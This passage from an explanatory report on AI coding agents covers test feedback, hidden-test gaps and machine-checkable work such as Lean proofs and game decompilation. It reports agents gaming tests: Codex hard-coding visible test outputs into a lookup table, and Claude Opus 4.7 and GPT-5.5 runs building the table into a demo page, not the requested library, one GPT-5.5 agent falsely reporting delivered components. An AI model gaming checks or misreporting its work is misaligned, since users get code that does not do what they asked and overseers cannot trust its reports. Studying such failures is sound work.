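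An AI judge read 526 failed attempts and found that in all but two, better testing by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before submission. In long attempts, agents also repeated the same command many times in a row, in one case 877 times. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of attempts with the shortest runs of repeated commands and 3.2% of those with the longest, but the repetition may be more a symptom of being stuck than a cause of failure.

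### Tests that reward the wrong program

Carlini's warning about imperfect checks came true for another C compiler. SpecBench gives agents visible tests to work with and grades them on hidden ones. In one run, OpenAI's Codex first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it used GCC to work out the correct output for each visible test and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up its input in the table and printed the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that ran the agent kept this version because its visible score was higher.

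Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, agents built each feature separately, and the features failed when a hidden test combined them. Adding combined tests to the visible set shrank the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. More tests seem to help when the agent could have written the right code but lacked a reason to.

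In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a subtler failure with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild a data table with sortable, selectable and resizable contents for Angular, a web application framework. The instructions asked for a reusable library that other developers could use to add the table to their own applications. A set of 222 tests operated a demonstration page in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original table's.

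Some agents never had access to the tests, while others could run them and see each test's name and whether it passed. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demonstration page used the library for sorting, selecting, resizing and moving around the table with the keyboard.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part of the library |
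|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Offered as an aid, "not as the goal" | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Offered as an aid, "not as the goal" | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Told to verify with them | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Told to verify with them | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

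Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. With them, they reached nearly perfect scores, but in seven of the twelve runs they had put some of the table's behaviour directly into the demonstration page. The matching part of the library was either missing or present and never used. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library at all, and the agent still reported that it had delivered the components. (The run that scored 161 is the exception that helps explain the others, because that agent never ran the tests, and it wrote a working library.)

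To confirm that a part was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced its code with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, the same change caused 12 of the 29 to fail.

Here the tests pass but the request remains unfulfilled, which is the reverse of a silent miss. The instructions for every run included the word "reusable", and the agents without tests acted on it. Test feedback apparently drew the other agents' attention to what the tests could measure. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Outside feedback can help an agent repair its work, as it did in the chains of twenty requests, but it can also narrow the agent's focus to what the feedback covers.

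The study covers 18 runs of one task, so how often this happens is unknown. The fault also depends on a gap in the tests, which ran the demonstration page although the user had asked for the library. A test using a second small application that imports the library and sorts a table would have failed immediately in the runs without a working sorting component.

### Work that a machine can check completely

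A program can check the entire result of some kinds of work. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

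At 17 million lines, the proof is about 170 times as long as Carlini's compiler, far too long for a million-token context window. But a change to one step of a Lean proof can't break another unnoticed, as happened in the compiler, because the check fails and shows where. Anyone working on a later step can use an earlier result without remembering its proof, because Lean has already checked it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of any such proof means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is usually short compared with the proof.

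Even a complete check covers only whether each step of a proof is valid, so Lean accepts a needlessly long proof as readily as a short one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer both the original proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November and is less than half a percent as long.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have a similar advantage. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), this work suits AI agents because a program can compare the result with the original game. If a rebuilt function compiles to the same instructions as the original, it is correct, and the agent can move on to the next one without keeping track of the whole game. The original game lets agents split the work into separate pieces, as GCC did for the kernel, but matching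 it doesn't show that the new source code is readable.

An exact match is weaker evidence when a program is compared only with its own output. In TinyMonOS, the new compiler compiled its own source code, the resulting compiler compiled that source again, and the two results were identical byte for byte. This proves that the compiler reproduces itself, but a compiler with a fault that its own code never triggers would also pass. Monperrus therefore also relied on a test that started the whole system, typed commands and compared the replies with the expected text.

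That test caught faults that produced no error message. Of the project's 113 faults, 45 were of this kind. In one case, the compiler misread the code for the backspace character as the letter b, so every b a user typed deleted a character, and the command `build` came back as `uild`. In another, the compiler calculated positions in a list wrongly but used the same wrong formula for writing and reading, so the errors cancelled out in every test the agent had written. The fault appeared only when a program read a list that Linux had created.

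The shop has an oracle for some changes, even though it has no original program to match and no proof to check. Before switching TinyMonOS to its own compiler, the agent rewrote the system in the simpler form of C while still building it with GCC, so it could confirm that each rewrite left the behaviour unchanged. The shop could likewise run last month's orders through the old and new versions of its code and compare the charges. A $19.99 order that now cost 20 cents would stand out even if the agent had never opened the callers. The comparison can't check a new feature such as refunds, because the old version produces no result to compare.
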